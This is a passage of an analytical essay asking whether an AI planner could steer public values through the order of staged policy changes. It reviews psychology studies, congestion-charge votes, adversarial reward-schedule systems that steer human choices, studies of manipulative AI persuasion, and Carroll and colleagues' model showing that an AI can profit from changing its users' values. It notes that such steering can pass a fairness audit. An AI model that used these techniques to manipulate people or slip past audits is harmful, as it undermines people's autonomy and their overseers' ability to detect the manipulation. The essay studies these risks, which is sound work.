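A stage of a plan can also affect people's judgement by changing what they see every day. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 84 Harvard students to act as a research-ethics board. Each student approved or rejected 240 short proposals, which the researchers had sorted into ethical, ambiguous and unethical using ratings from several hundred other people. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it was a remedy for itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch.

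For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, the unethical share fell after the first 96 proposals, reaching about 4% in the last 72. As unethical proposals became rare, these students started to reject ambiguous ones that they would probably have approved at the beginning. Students in the other group kept to the same standard.

The same thing happened when students judged whether faces looked threatening and whether dots were blue. As blue dots became rare, the students began to call purple ones blue. Warning them that blue dots would become rarer, telling them to be consistent, or paying them for consistency made no difference. The researchers tested these measures only with the dots, so a warning might still help an ethics board.

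This could work against a planner. If the early stages of a plan eliminate serious crime, people may judge the later stages more strictly and refuse things they would once have accepted. The danger is that if a stage made intrusions on privacy common, people might stop counting the milder ones as intrusions. Levari and colleagues found a similar effect when they made blue dots more common and students became less willing to call a dot blue, but that experiment had only 22 participants and tested only judgements of colour.

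The two groups of students saw different mixtures of proposals, so this isn't strictly an order effect. Order matters indirectly, since it determines what people have seen in the years before each vote.

Other researchers have found the effect too, but not in every task. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies* (Dolan, 2022) reports on experiments in which seeing a large share of thin bodies changed what people considered a normal weight for a woman. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) explain that visual search usually shows the reverse effect, with people becoming less willing to identify an ambiguous item as the target when targets are rare. The direction therefore depends on the task, and nobody knows which task a vote on a society's future would resemble. The ethics-board experiment is a single study of students at one university,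 and FORRT, a site that coordinates replications, lists the paper as a candidate for replication on its page *Prevalence-induced concept change*.

The students had no stake in the proposals, so they weren't rationalising. They did learn that bad proposals had become rare, but that doesn't make it any worse to give people an itchy plant. Some may have assumed that a board member ought to reject a reasonable share of proposals, and adjusted. Their values may not have changed either, since someone can care just as much about protecting volunteers and still have a different threshold for rejecting proposals. A vote on the next stage would depend on people's thresholds, but thresholds that move with the mixture of cases may move back if the earlier mixture returns.

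### The days around a policy's start

Participants in these experiments didn't have to live with any change. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) compared people's opinions just before and just after unavoidable changes took effect.

Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, surveyed people about San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. Those who answered on the Tuesday after the ban began were more positive about it than those who answered on the Tuesday before, according to *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science. She then surveyed smokers in Ontario twice, around the start of a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Those who took the second survey after the ban began said they had done less of their smoking in those places than they had reported the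 first time. Those who took it shortly before the ban gave much the same answers both times. Smokers seem to have revised their memories to make the ban look like a smaller loss.

In the largest study, Laurin asked 621 Americans about Donald Trump's presidency in December 2016, in the week before his inauguration, and just after it. Opinions improved once he took office, even among people who had wanted another candidate or thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

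Learning is a poor explanation for changes this fast, because hardly anyone learns how a ban works in its first few days. Laurin also asked the Americans whether they had recently learned anything that changed their opinion of Trump. The shift appeared whether or not they said they had, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*. She concludes that people rationalise a new situation once it feels real and they feel stuck with it.

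In a classic type of experiment on rationalising, people who agree to argue against their own opinion are supposed to move towards the position they argued for. A large attempt to reproduce this failed, and *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) concludes that there are substantial concerns about the method's reliability. Laurin used a different method, so the failure doesn't refute her findings, but it weakens the broader idea that people readily change their attitudes to relieve discomfort. Her surveys also covered only days or weeks, which is too short to tell whether the new opinions lasted.

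If Laurin is right, polls taken before a policy starts will overestimate the opposition it meets afterwards. A planner that could ask for approval a week after starting a stage would get more of it than one that had to ask a week before, even if nobody had learned anything in between. Approval would also rise most for the stages people felt least able to reverse, which are also the ones where an independent second opinion would be most useful.

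### Four votes on congestion charging

Congestion charges, which drivers pay to enter a city at busy times, provide evidence over years instead of days. Four cities have put one to a vote, with different amounts of experience beforehand:

| City | Vote | Experience of the charge before the vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | 2005 | None | 74% against |
| Stockholm | 2006 | A seven-month trial, which had ended | 51–53% in favour |
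| Manchester | 2008 | None | 79% against |
| Gothenburg | 2014 | About 20 months, with the charge still running | 57% against |

The campaign group Transport & Environment argued in *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging* that people change their minds when a trial shows them the benefits. It contrasted Stockholm with Edinburgh, where people voted before any charge began.

Opinion in Stockholm did change. Just before the trial began in January 2006, only 34% of people said they would probably or most likely vote for a permanent charge, according to TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*. Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) reports 43% from a poll at about the same time. Both figures are well below the yes vote in September, which reports put at between 51.3% and 53%. The reports differ probably because some count blank ballots. Eliasson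 (2014), in *The role of attitude structures, direct experience and reframing*, found that opinion had worsened between the decision to hold the trial and its start. Over the following years, it went from two-thirds against the charge to more than two-thirds in favour.

Learning is a plausible explanation here. Traffic into the charging zone fell by 22% during the trial and almost returned to its old level afterwards, so people had seen the city with the charge and then without it again before they voted. The charge was also off on the day of the vote, so anyone who simply preferred whatever was in place should have voted no.

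Support kept growing while the charge was off. *Swedish Support for Congestion Charge at All Time High* (Streetsblog NYC, 2007) reports a poll of 1,021 people in which 67% said it was good that the new government had decided to bring the charge back. Some may have approved of the government respecting the vote, and others may already have been rationalising a charge they knew was coming.

The city also temporarily expanded public transport during the trial (ACCESS Magazine, 2016), so residents were judging the two together. *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* (Winslott Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues, 2009) found that almost half of the people in a county-wide survey said the trial period had changed their attitude, mostly towards support. It also found that the press changed its attitude at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether press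 coverage influenced public opinion or followed it.

The result also depends on whose votes are counted. About half of the neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, and *The Stockholm congestion charging system* reports that a majority in the county was against the charge when all the votes were added together. That total is skewed towards opposition, because most of the municipalities where polls had shown more support didn't hold a vote.

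Stockholm is a less reassuring precedent for stage-by-stage approval than it looks, because its residents never approved the trial. The Green party forced it through, according to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*. With support at 34% or 43%, a vote beforehand would probably have failed, as Edinburgh's did. A rule meant to protect residents from stages they don't want might then have kept them from trying a charge they came to support.

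In Gothenburg, the charge began in January 2013, and people again became more positive about it. For *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016) surveyed residents by post before and after the charge began. They compared several possible causes of the change in attitudes, including benefits or costs that differed from what people expected, approval of how the city used the money, and changes in attitudes to related matters. They found that the main cause was *status quo bias*, a preference for an existing arrangement because it already exists. None of the improvement came from benefits that were larger than people had expected, which Börjesson and colleagues stress because many people assume that experience changes attitudes in this way.

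Even so, Gothenburg voted against its charge in September 2014. The vote was advisory, and the politicians kept the charge, which was helping to pay for a disputed rail tunnel. Some residents may have been voting on the tunnel rather than the charge. Twenty months of living with the charge had increased support for it, as expected, but not to a majority.

The votes were the opposite of what status quo bias would predict. Stockholm voted for the charge when it was off, and Gothenburg voted against it when it was on. One reading is that people in Stockholm mostly learned, while people in Gothenburg mostly got used to the charge. But the timing of the votes was not randomly assigned, and the cities differed in their traffic, politics and plans for the money. With four votes, any of those differences could explain the results.

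Asking residents for their reasons may not help much either. Eliasson compared what Stockholm's residents said about themselves with the actual changes, and found that they seem to have missed about three-quarters of the drop in their own car trips and over half of the shift in their own opinions. That weakens Laurin's check on whether her participants had learned something, since people who don't notice that they have changed their minds can't say why they did. It also makes it harder to monitor a staged transformation by asking people whether it has changed them.

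### From one law to the next

The evidence from real policies so far concerns whether people come to accept a change they already live with. It would be more useful to a planner if one change led people to accept a different one later.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh described several ways that adopting one policy can make another more likely, even if many supporters of the first would have opposed the second. Some of these don't involve anyone changing their mind. For example, once a city has paid for street cameras, adding facial recognition is cheap, so voters who thought the full system too expensive may accept the upgrade.

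In what Volokh calls an *attitude-altering* slippery slope, the first law changes what people think is right. Most people don't have time to study most issues, so they take the existence of a law as a sign that the principle behind it is sound. In one of Volokh's recurring examples, gun registration, a law that lets the state closely supervise gun ownership may lead people to think such supervision is legitimate, and so to be less opposed to a ban.

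At first this is a kind of learning, because people treat the law as they would expert advice. It can become a change of values if they come to hold the principle for its own sake. But it would be a poor way to learn in a staged transformation. If a policy exists only because voters approved it, its existence is not independent evidence that they were right, so by stage four they would partly be deferring to their own earlier judgements.

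Volokh explains how this could happen, but not how often it does. Court rulings offer some evidence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's article on congestion pricing, support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling that established a right to abortion, while the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage had a smaller effect on opinion. To tell how much the rulings contributed, we would need to know how opinion would have changed without them. Support for same-sex marriage, for example, had already been growing for years.

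The Gothenburg survey comes closer to a direct test. Börjesson and colleagues asked people about the environment, fairness, taxation and the use of prices in general. If living with the charge had altered people's attitudes in Volokh's sense, their answers should have changed, and that change should have explained much of their new support for the charge. It explained some of the new support but not a large part, because people had got used to this particular charge without changing their other views much.

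In January 2016, Stockholm introduced something like a second stage of its congestion charge. The peak charge rose by 75% and drivers started paying to use the Essinge bypass as well, as *The Swedish Congestion Charges* describes. By then, people had lived with a congestion charge for almost ten years, and support had been growing since it began. After the changes, support fell, according to the International Transport Forum's *Swedish congestion charges*.

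These residents resemble people in the privacy example who grow fond of the mood device but care no less about privacy. They would vote to keep the mood device and still refuse the thought-reading one, so the planner couldn't use the first to get the second approved. The planner would still have some power to decide between alternatives. If a society could adopt only one of two systems, whichever came first would have the advantage, just as von Weizsäcker thought each population would cling to its own national health system.

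Deeper values could still change. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, note that studies following people over many years have found their political attitudes remarkably stable. But most of those people lived in societies whose institutions changed slowly. A congestion charge makes some car journeys slightly more expensive, and a ban on plastic bottles affects people even less. Both are tiny changes compared with ending paid work or adding fifty years to people's lives. A person could keep the same values through many small policies and still lose them in an upheaval of that size.

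Schwitzgebel and Cushman also compared only a handful of orders, which they had picked in advance. A system that could test thousands of sequences and learn from each response might find much stronger effects.

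## Can an algorithm learn which sequence will steer people?

Researchers have built small-scale versions of a system that searches for the most effective sequence, and have tested them on people pressing buttons for small payments. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced a competition to test whether a mathematical model of how people learn can steer their choices better than psychological intuition can. They called the model-based approach *choice engineering*.

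### A hundred clicks

Each participant chooses between two buttons 100 times and earns a cent whenever the chosen button carries a reward. A designer decides in which trials each button carries a reward and must place exactly 25 on each, so neither button is better overall. The designer tries to get people to press one button, the target, as often as possible. There are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to place 25 rewards among 100 trials, so two buttons allow roughly 6 × 10⁴⁶ schedules.

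Timing matters because participants see only the result for the button they pressed. A reward on the other button counts towards its 25 even if nobody collects it. A standard model of learning called Q-learning shows how a designer can exploit this. The model keeps an estimate of what each button is worth and updates it after each press of that button:

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (reward − old estimate)

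The reward is 1 or 0, and *a* sets how fast the simulated person learns. Suppose both estimates start at 0.25 and *a* is 0.2. Two rewarded presses of the target raise its estimate to 0.52, and two unrewarded presses of the other button lower its estimate to 0.16. The simulated person now mostly presses the target. The other button's estimate stays at 0.16 until they press it again, so the designer can use up that button's rewards while they are pressing the target.

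A designer without a model might put the target's rewards at the beginning and the other button's at the end, because first impressions tend to stick. A designer with a model can use it as a stand-in for a person, and search for the schedule that makes it press the target most often. Dan and Loewenstein compared these approaches on simulated people who followed the Q-learning model. They also trained a neural network to place each reward after seeing what the simulated person had done so far. These are the shares of presses that went to the target, where chance would give 50%:

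| How the designer places the rewards | Schedule fixed in advance | Schedule adapts to each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the correct model | 64% | 70% |
| Search with the wrong model | 53% | 52% |
| Target's rewards first, the other's last | 55% | not tested |

A designer with the correct model did much better than the rule of thumb, but one with the wrong model, CATIE, did slightly worse than one with no model. CATIE combines several habits that psychologists have seen in people, such as following trends and repeating the last choice.

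### Two winners

The organisers then tested the competitors' entries on 3,521 people recruited online. Two papers drew seemingly opposite conclusions from the results. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, found that choice engineering was the most successful method. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reported that the winning schedule came from CATIE and clearly beat the schedules from Q-learning. CATIE was therefore a better guide to real people than Q-learning, even though it was the wrong model for the simulated people of 2019.

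But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that an entry built on intuition outperformed every other. People who faced this entry, called RaCaS ("regularity as carrot and stick"), pressed the target 69.8% of the time.

Both claims can be true because the competition had two tracks. In the static track, designers wrote out the whole schedule in advance. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that placed each reward after seeing the participant's earlier choices. RaCaS was a dynamic entry, and it beat every other entry in both tracks. The organisers' claim about quantitative models almost certainly concerns the static track, which Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say is the one the organisers' 2023 write-up covered. The 69.8% is an average over the 262 of 3,521 participants who faced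 RaCaS.

Even in the static track, the models didn't win by much. Comparisons in the RaCaS paper imply that the best fixed schedule reached about 65%. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, gives roughly 64% for the team's own best fixed schedule, also based on intuition, and says the difference from the winner wasn't significant. Hebrew University describes CATIE's lead over intuitive schedules as significant, which could still be true of those schedules as a group.

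For a staged transformation, the difference between the fixed and adaptive tracks matters more than whether a model or a hunch chose the sequence. A fixed schedule is like publishing the whole plan before the first stage, while an adaptive one is like proposing each stage after seeing how people responded to the last. If the best fixed schedule reached 65% and the best adaptive one 70%, then a designer who committed to everything in advance could achieve about three-quarters of the steering. The comparison is rough because the two entries came from different teams using different methods.

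When the designers of RaCaS tried schedules on colleagues, the colleagues often said they had worked out the logic, so the designers built RaCaS around a pattern people could find. At first, every second press of the target earns a reward, then every third, and later every fourth and fifth. If a participant tries the other button, the pattern stops and resumes only after they return to the target. Most of the other button's rewards fall at the very end or in trials where the target is also about to give a reward, when the participant is unlikely to try the other button.

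This cost the participants money. On average they earned no more than they would have by pressing at random. Those who divided their presses fairly evenly found 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for everyone else.

The effect was also large by the standards of the field, with a Cohen's *d* of 1.16. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier research on nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. It estimated their average effect at only 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because many of those nudges had to work in ordinary life, where many other things compete for people's attention. But a typical nudge also gets only one attempt at each decision, whereas RaCaS gets a hundred and can adjust after each one.

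### Training against an imitation

The RaCaS team had to notice something about people before they could exploit it. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) presents a four-step method that automates that discovery as well.

1. The researchers record how people behave in a task when nobody is trying to steer them.
2. They train a neural network to predict each person's next choice from everything that person has done and seen so far. This network, the *learner model*, is an imitation of a human player.
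3. They freeze the learner model and train a second system, the *adversary*, against it. In each trial, the adversary decides what the learner model will see or earn, and it scores whenever the learner model does what the researchers want. Training takes hundreds of thousands of steps, which is why they use an imitation. Real people would be far too slow.
4. They run the adversary on new people. In its adaptive form, the learner model keeps track of each person's choices, and the adversary uses that record to decide what comes next.

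The researchers gave the adversary the competition's budget of 25 rewards per button so that it couldn't simply reward people for pressing the target. They also tried the method on a test of self-control and a game about trust.

| Task | People who supplied training data | New people tested | What the adversary controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | 484 | 157 | When each button carries a reward | 70% of presses went to the target |
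| Press or hold back | 770 | 139 | The order of the shapes on the screen | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 in random order |
| Trust game | 232 | 209 with a selfish adversary, 155 with a fair one | How much of an investment to pay back | Each adversary moved the earnings towards its aim |

In the two-button task, the adversary did about as well as RaCaS, although it started with no information about what attracts people. It rewarded the target steadily at the start and then less often, which saved rewards for later without putting people off. Once someone had settled on the target, it used up the other button's rewards. If they went back to the other button, it briefly rewarded the target more often.

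The adversary also learned to exploit people who often alternated between buttons. After trying the other button and getting nothing, they tended to return to the target on the next press, so the adversary put a reward on the other button for that press.

An auditor who counted the rewards would find 25 on each button and might conclude that the schedule was fair. A planner could pass the same kind of audit. In the privacy example, a planner that offered the mood device first and anonymity second could truthfully say that it had put both proposals to a vote and people had turned anonymity down.

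Only the second of the three tasks strictly isolates order, because in the other two, what people saw depended partly on what they chose. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90% of them, and hold back for the rare kind. The adversary could only rearrange the shapes, without access to participants' responses, yet people made 23% more errors than when the order was random. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people make more mistakes, but didn't bunch them all together, because people can stay alert for a short burst.

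In the trust game, each participant got 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest some with a partner. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary, playing the partner, decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another, trained to equalize both sides' earnings, left a smaller gap between them. So the same method can serve a fair aim as well as a selfish one, although in both cases the researchers, not the participants, chose the aim.

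A planner might do something similar with the stages of a plan, by putting the pleasant ones first and relying on the trust they build to get the unpleasant ones approved. This could work without changing anybody's values, as long as people judged the next stage by how the last one went, and letting them do that is one of the main reasons for having stages.

### Looking for signs of steering

In *Attractor Inversion*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to tell from the outside whether a system is doing this. They fitted neural networks with only four internal units to people's choices in a two-button task and a press-or-hold-back task. Because the networks are so small, researchers can work out where a person's inclination would settle if the same event kept happening. They call that settling point a *fixed point*.

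For repeated presses without a reward, the fixed point was −0.24 in ordinary conditions and +1.11 under an adversary. If we read these numbers as the log odds of choosing that button, people would choose it about 44% and 75% of the time, respectively. A losing streak therefore normally leaves people slightly inclined to try the other button, but under the adversary's influence they tended to stay with the same one.

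George and colleagues conclude that an adversary changes people's whole pattern of response rather than nudging one choice at a time. Part of that change could be ordinary learning, since someone who has learned that a button gives a reward only occasionally has good reason to keep pressing it when no reward comes.

Their proposed audit fits one of these small networks to each user's records, calculates its fixed point, and flags any user who has drifted outside the normal range. They also found that people's initial fixed points predicted how easily an adversary would steer them, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% who resisted had started out nearly indifferent between the options. A company could use this to find the most susceptible users, as could a regulator trying to protect them.

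The audit would be hard to apply to a staged transformation. It needs long records of similar choices from each person, but a society might vote on only four or five stages, each about something different. It also needs a group that nobody has steered, to establish what is normal. If everyone lives through the same stages, there is no such group, so auditors have to guess the no-action baseline.

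### From buttons to values

These experiments could steer people's choices by changing their beliefs, so their values did not need to change. In the two-button task, participants want pennies throughout, but they come to believe something different about which button pays. This is learning in the last section's sense, except that participants learn something false because the designer has arranged which evidence they see. They would probably lose their preference for the target if they saw the full schedule afterwards, whereas someone who had come to care less about privacy after ten years with the mood device would have no mistake of that kind to correct.

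RaCaS may be a partial exception, if people came to enjoy the pattern for its own sake. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as a dislike of uncertainty.

The stakes and the timescale are also tiny, at one cent a press for 100 presses. In ordinary life, people can compare experiences with others who chose differently, and someone with a grievance can publish the schedule, but a participant alone at a screen has neither source of help.

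The search also depended on an accurate model of the person. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary for Q-learning reached only 58.1% against their model of people, and their adversary for people reached 55.2% against a Q-learner. The adversary for people reached 76.4% against the model of people but did worse against real people. They warn that an adversary may push people into situations that never came up in the training data, where the model's predictions will be poor.

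A staged transformation would consist almost entirely of such situations. The two-button adversary could learn from 484 people who had all done the same task, but there is no comparable set of records for societies that ended paid work.

A planner might get around some of this by starting with a few cities and watching what happened, or by learning from people's conversations with their AI advisers. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest a loop for designing experiments, in which researchers test a sequence on people, retrain the learner model on the results and repeat until the sequence works. They conjecture that this will usually succeed. Each stage of a transformation would similarly supply data for the next, but a planner couldn't rerun a stage that had gone wrong.

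The planner's ignorance also protects people less than the simulations suggest, because RaCaS did well without a fitted model of the participants. It succeeded because its designers were right about one thing people like. A very capable planner could draw on everything psychologists have written on the subject.

### Steering by argument

Other experiments have measured how well AI systems change people's minds by talking to them. They test what the system says and don't show whether the order of a series of changes would matter.

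Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make imaginary decisions about money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed it with either a neutral assistant or one secretly instructed to push a harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with the manipulative assistants, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative assistants, compared with 28.3% or 35.8% with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). Adding a list of psychological tactics to the secret instructions made little difference.

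Between 76% and 87% of people who had dealt with a manipulative assistant still called it helpful, depending on the assistant and the type of decision. A planner's approval ratings might therefore be a poor guide to whether it was steering anyone.

The effects of argument seem to fade, though. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most about British policy questions. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the topics and prepared for them. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can produce. When the researchers limited an AI system to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

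Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, an AI system raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

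So a planner that relied on a single conversation would lose most of its influence within a year. But the effect only has to last until polling day to sway a vote, and the result of the vote may be hard to reverse. Living with a change also differs from hearing an argument for it, because people experience the change every day.

### Long-term use of AI assistants

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to AI systems regularly, and a study that followed their values over several years would be better evidence than any of this. The studies that have measured values so far used short conversations, and their results differ on how long the effects last.

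*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 200 adults completed three rounds of reading about someone with a dilemma, writing advice and filling in a questionnaire about their own values. In the second round, some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the others read a fixed answer written by AI. The conversations shifted people's priorities towards more personal concerns, but only temporarily. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports changes that persisted.

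Longer studies mostly measure other things. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on how people's interactions with AI change over time, notes that controlled trials typically last only weeks. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people felt closer to a chatbot and told it more about themselves over successive sessions. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) covers a year but examines unhealthy patterns of use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which neither the type of chatbot nor the type of conversation significantly affected the outcomes. Heavier users did worse, but they had chosen how much to use the chatbot, so it may not have been the cause.

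The work closest to the planner's case is *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). In two of its experiments, people who had shared their feelings with an AI system became more likely to choose AI over a human the next time, which resembles von Weizsäcker's adaptive preferences. A further study, run with OpenAI, looked for changes in preference over a month of daily use. But a preference for confiding in AI is still a preference about something people have just tried, like Gothenburg's growing tolerance of its congestion charge. To find out whether a planner could use one change to prepare people for a different one, researchers would have to give two groups the same AI services in opposite orders and compare their values a year or more later.

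## Would a planner steer people's values without being asked to?

The reward schedules and adversaries were designed to steer people. A planner's developers would more likely ask it for plans that people will approve of, without mentioning anyone's values. The planner might change people's values anyway if that were the easiest way to win approval.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In the model, a system's incentive to influence people depends on whose approval it maximises and over how long a period.

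### A model in which the judge can change

Engineers often describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents what people want, and it never changes.

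Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their model has five parts:

- *S* is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" a person can be in. Each one, written *θ*, covers everything that affects how the person judges things, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- *A* is the set of actions available to the system.
- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* turns world *s* into world *s*′ and, at the same time, turns a person in state *θ* into one in state *θ*′.
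- *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that a person in state *θ* gives to the step from *s* to *s*′. There is a separate reward function for each *θ*.

In a staged transformation, each action is a stage, *s* is the condition of the society, and *θ* is the state of mind in which people vote. Under the fourth part of the model, a stage can change the people who judge the next one. Because *θ* includes beliefs, learning a fact counts as such a change, just as coming to care less about privacy does.

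Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could describe a whole society if *θ* stood for people's combined preferences. That works best when people broadly agree. The town council's majority preferences formed a cycle, which no single set of scores can represent.

Their simplest example is about a man called Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Bob's scores depend on which state he is in:

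| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the developers add up the scores Bob gives at each step, using whatever opinions he holds at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this total *real-time reward*. The first conspiracy theory costs the system 100 points, but each later one earns 100:

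| Number of steps | Total if the system never influences Bob | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With more than two steps, the system does best by converting Bob immediately and keeping him converted. The developers asked it only to satisfy Bob, but he is easier to satisfy once he has been converted.

### When influence pays

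Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this result beyond Bob. It covers simplified problems with no chance events and two possible sets of values, in which a particular action switches a person from the old values to the new ones for good. The theorem compares two long-run averages:

- the average score per step that the system can earn after the switch, judged by the new values
- the best average score per step it can earn without ever making the switch, judged by the old values

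If the first average is higher, a system that maximises real-time reward will make the switch, provided it plans far enough ahead. It loses reward once, when it switches, but gains reward at every later step. If changing someone loses 1,000 points and then earns one extra point per day, the system recovers the loss in under three years.

The condition is easy to meet, because the new values only have to be easier to satisfy than the old ones, not better. A planner that plans decades ahead would have plenty of time to make up for an unpopular start.

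Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent this kind of steering. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so a short-sighted system can't carry them out or doesn't gain enough from them. But others bring an immediate reward and do their damage later. For example, a recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, although users then lose trust in its suggestions. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead. Similarly, a planner that considered only the next vote might propose a popular stage that people later regretted.

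A defender of real-time reward could object that if Bob dreads spending the rest of his life as a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first step far below −100, and lower still when more steps remain. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and each Bob could keep making his scores more extreme to outweigh the other's, without end. They add that philosophers dispute whether scores from different selves of the same person can be compared at all. But developers who add up approval ratings from different years are making that comparison anyway, and the planner will act on the total.

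### Whose values should count?

Real-time reward is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. They also test these objectives on Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet, and his AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life once he had it.

| Objective | Whose values judge each step | What happens to Bob | What happens to Derek |
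|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | Left alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | Becomes a poet |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone | Becomes a poet |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, with all later steps ignored | Left alone | Becomes a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had if the system had done nothing | Left alone | Becomes a poet |
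| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system may not alter how their values develop | Left alone | Left alone |
| Privileged reward | One set that the developers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to hold | Left alone | Left alone |

*Final reward* restricts the system least, because only the people it has changed judge the outcome. Even if there is only one step, the system scores higher by converting Bob, since he will rate the conversion at 100 afterwards, compared with 10 if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare responses after reading them.

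Under *initial reward*, the system gains nothing from persuading Bob to believe in conspiracy theories, which makes this objective look safer. But if he already believed in them when the system learned his values, it would keep him believing them, and pull him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Derek's case illustrates a different problem. The system satisfies his original ambition by making him a poet, and keeps encouraging him even though he scores his new life at −10 per step.

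Stage-by-stage approval most resembles real-time reward, because the people living at each point judge the next stage by the values they have then. Developers would be giving a planner something close to real-time reward if they scored it on its total approval across all the votes, and myopic reward if they scored it only on the next vote.

One important difference is that voters can veto a stage. A system that maximises a total can accept a loss of 100 points now to gain more later. If Bob had a vote, he would refuse the first conspiracy theory, and the system would never reach the steps he enjoys. Stage-by-stage approval therefore protects people from influence they dislike when it starts.

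Letting people vote on each change doesn't protect them when the first step is attractive. In the privacy example, people approved the mood device with a score of 0.5 and later approved the thought-reading device with a score of 2.7. No other order gets as much total approval, so a planner scored on that total would put the mood device first.

Reconsidering regularly may not fix this, because people who have changed can ask to stay changed. Carroll and colleagues give this warning about the systems they study, whose developers could relearn people's preferences every so often. The converted Bob would sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories, and a new survey would record his wishes accurately. Asking again would help Derek, because he would say he was miserable. Asking for approval repeatedly can therefore catch changes that people come to regret, but it can't catch a change that leads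 people to approve of it.

The scores alone also can't show which changes to prevent. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she is energised she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue. Diana's scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would object to converting Bob, and a rule that uses only the scores can't treat the two cases differently.

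### A veto for every possible self

One way to avoid deciding which changes are legitimate is to accept only plans that every version of a person would accept. Carroll and colleagues call this standard *unambiguous desirability*. A plan meets it if the plan is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reachable set of values, meaning every set that people could come to hold under some policy. In symbols, a policy *π* must satisfy

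*EU*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*π*) ≥ *EU*<sub>*θ*</sub>(doing nothing) for every reachable *θ*,

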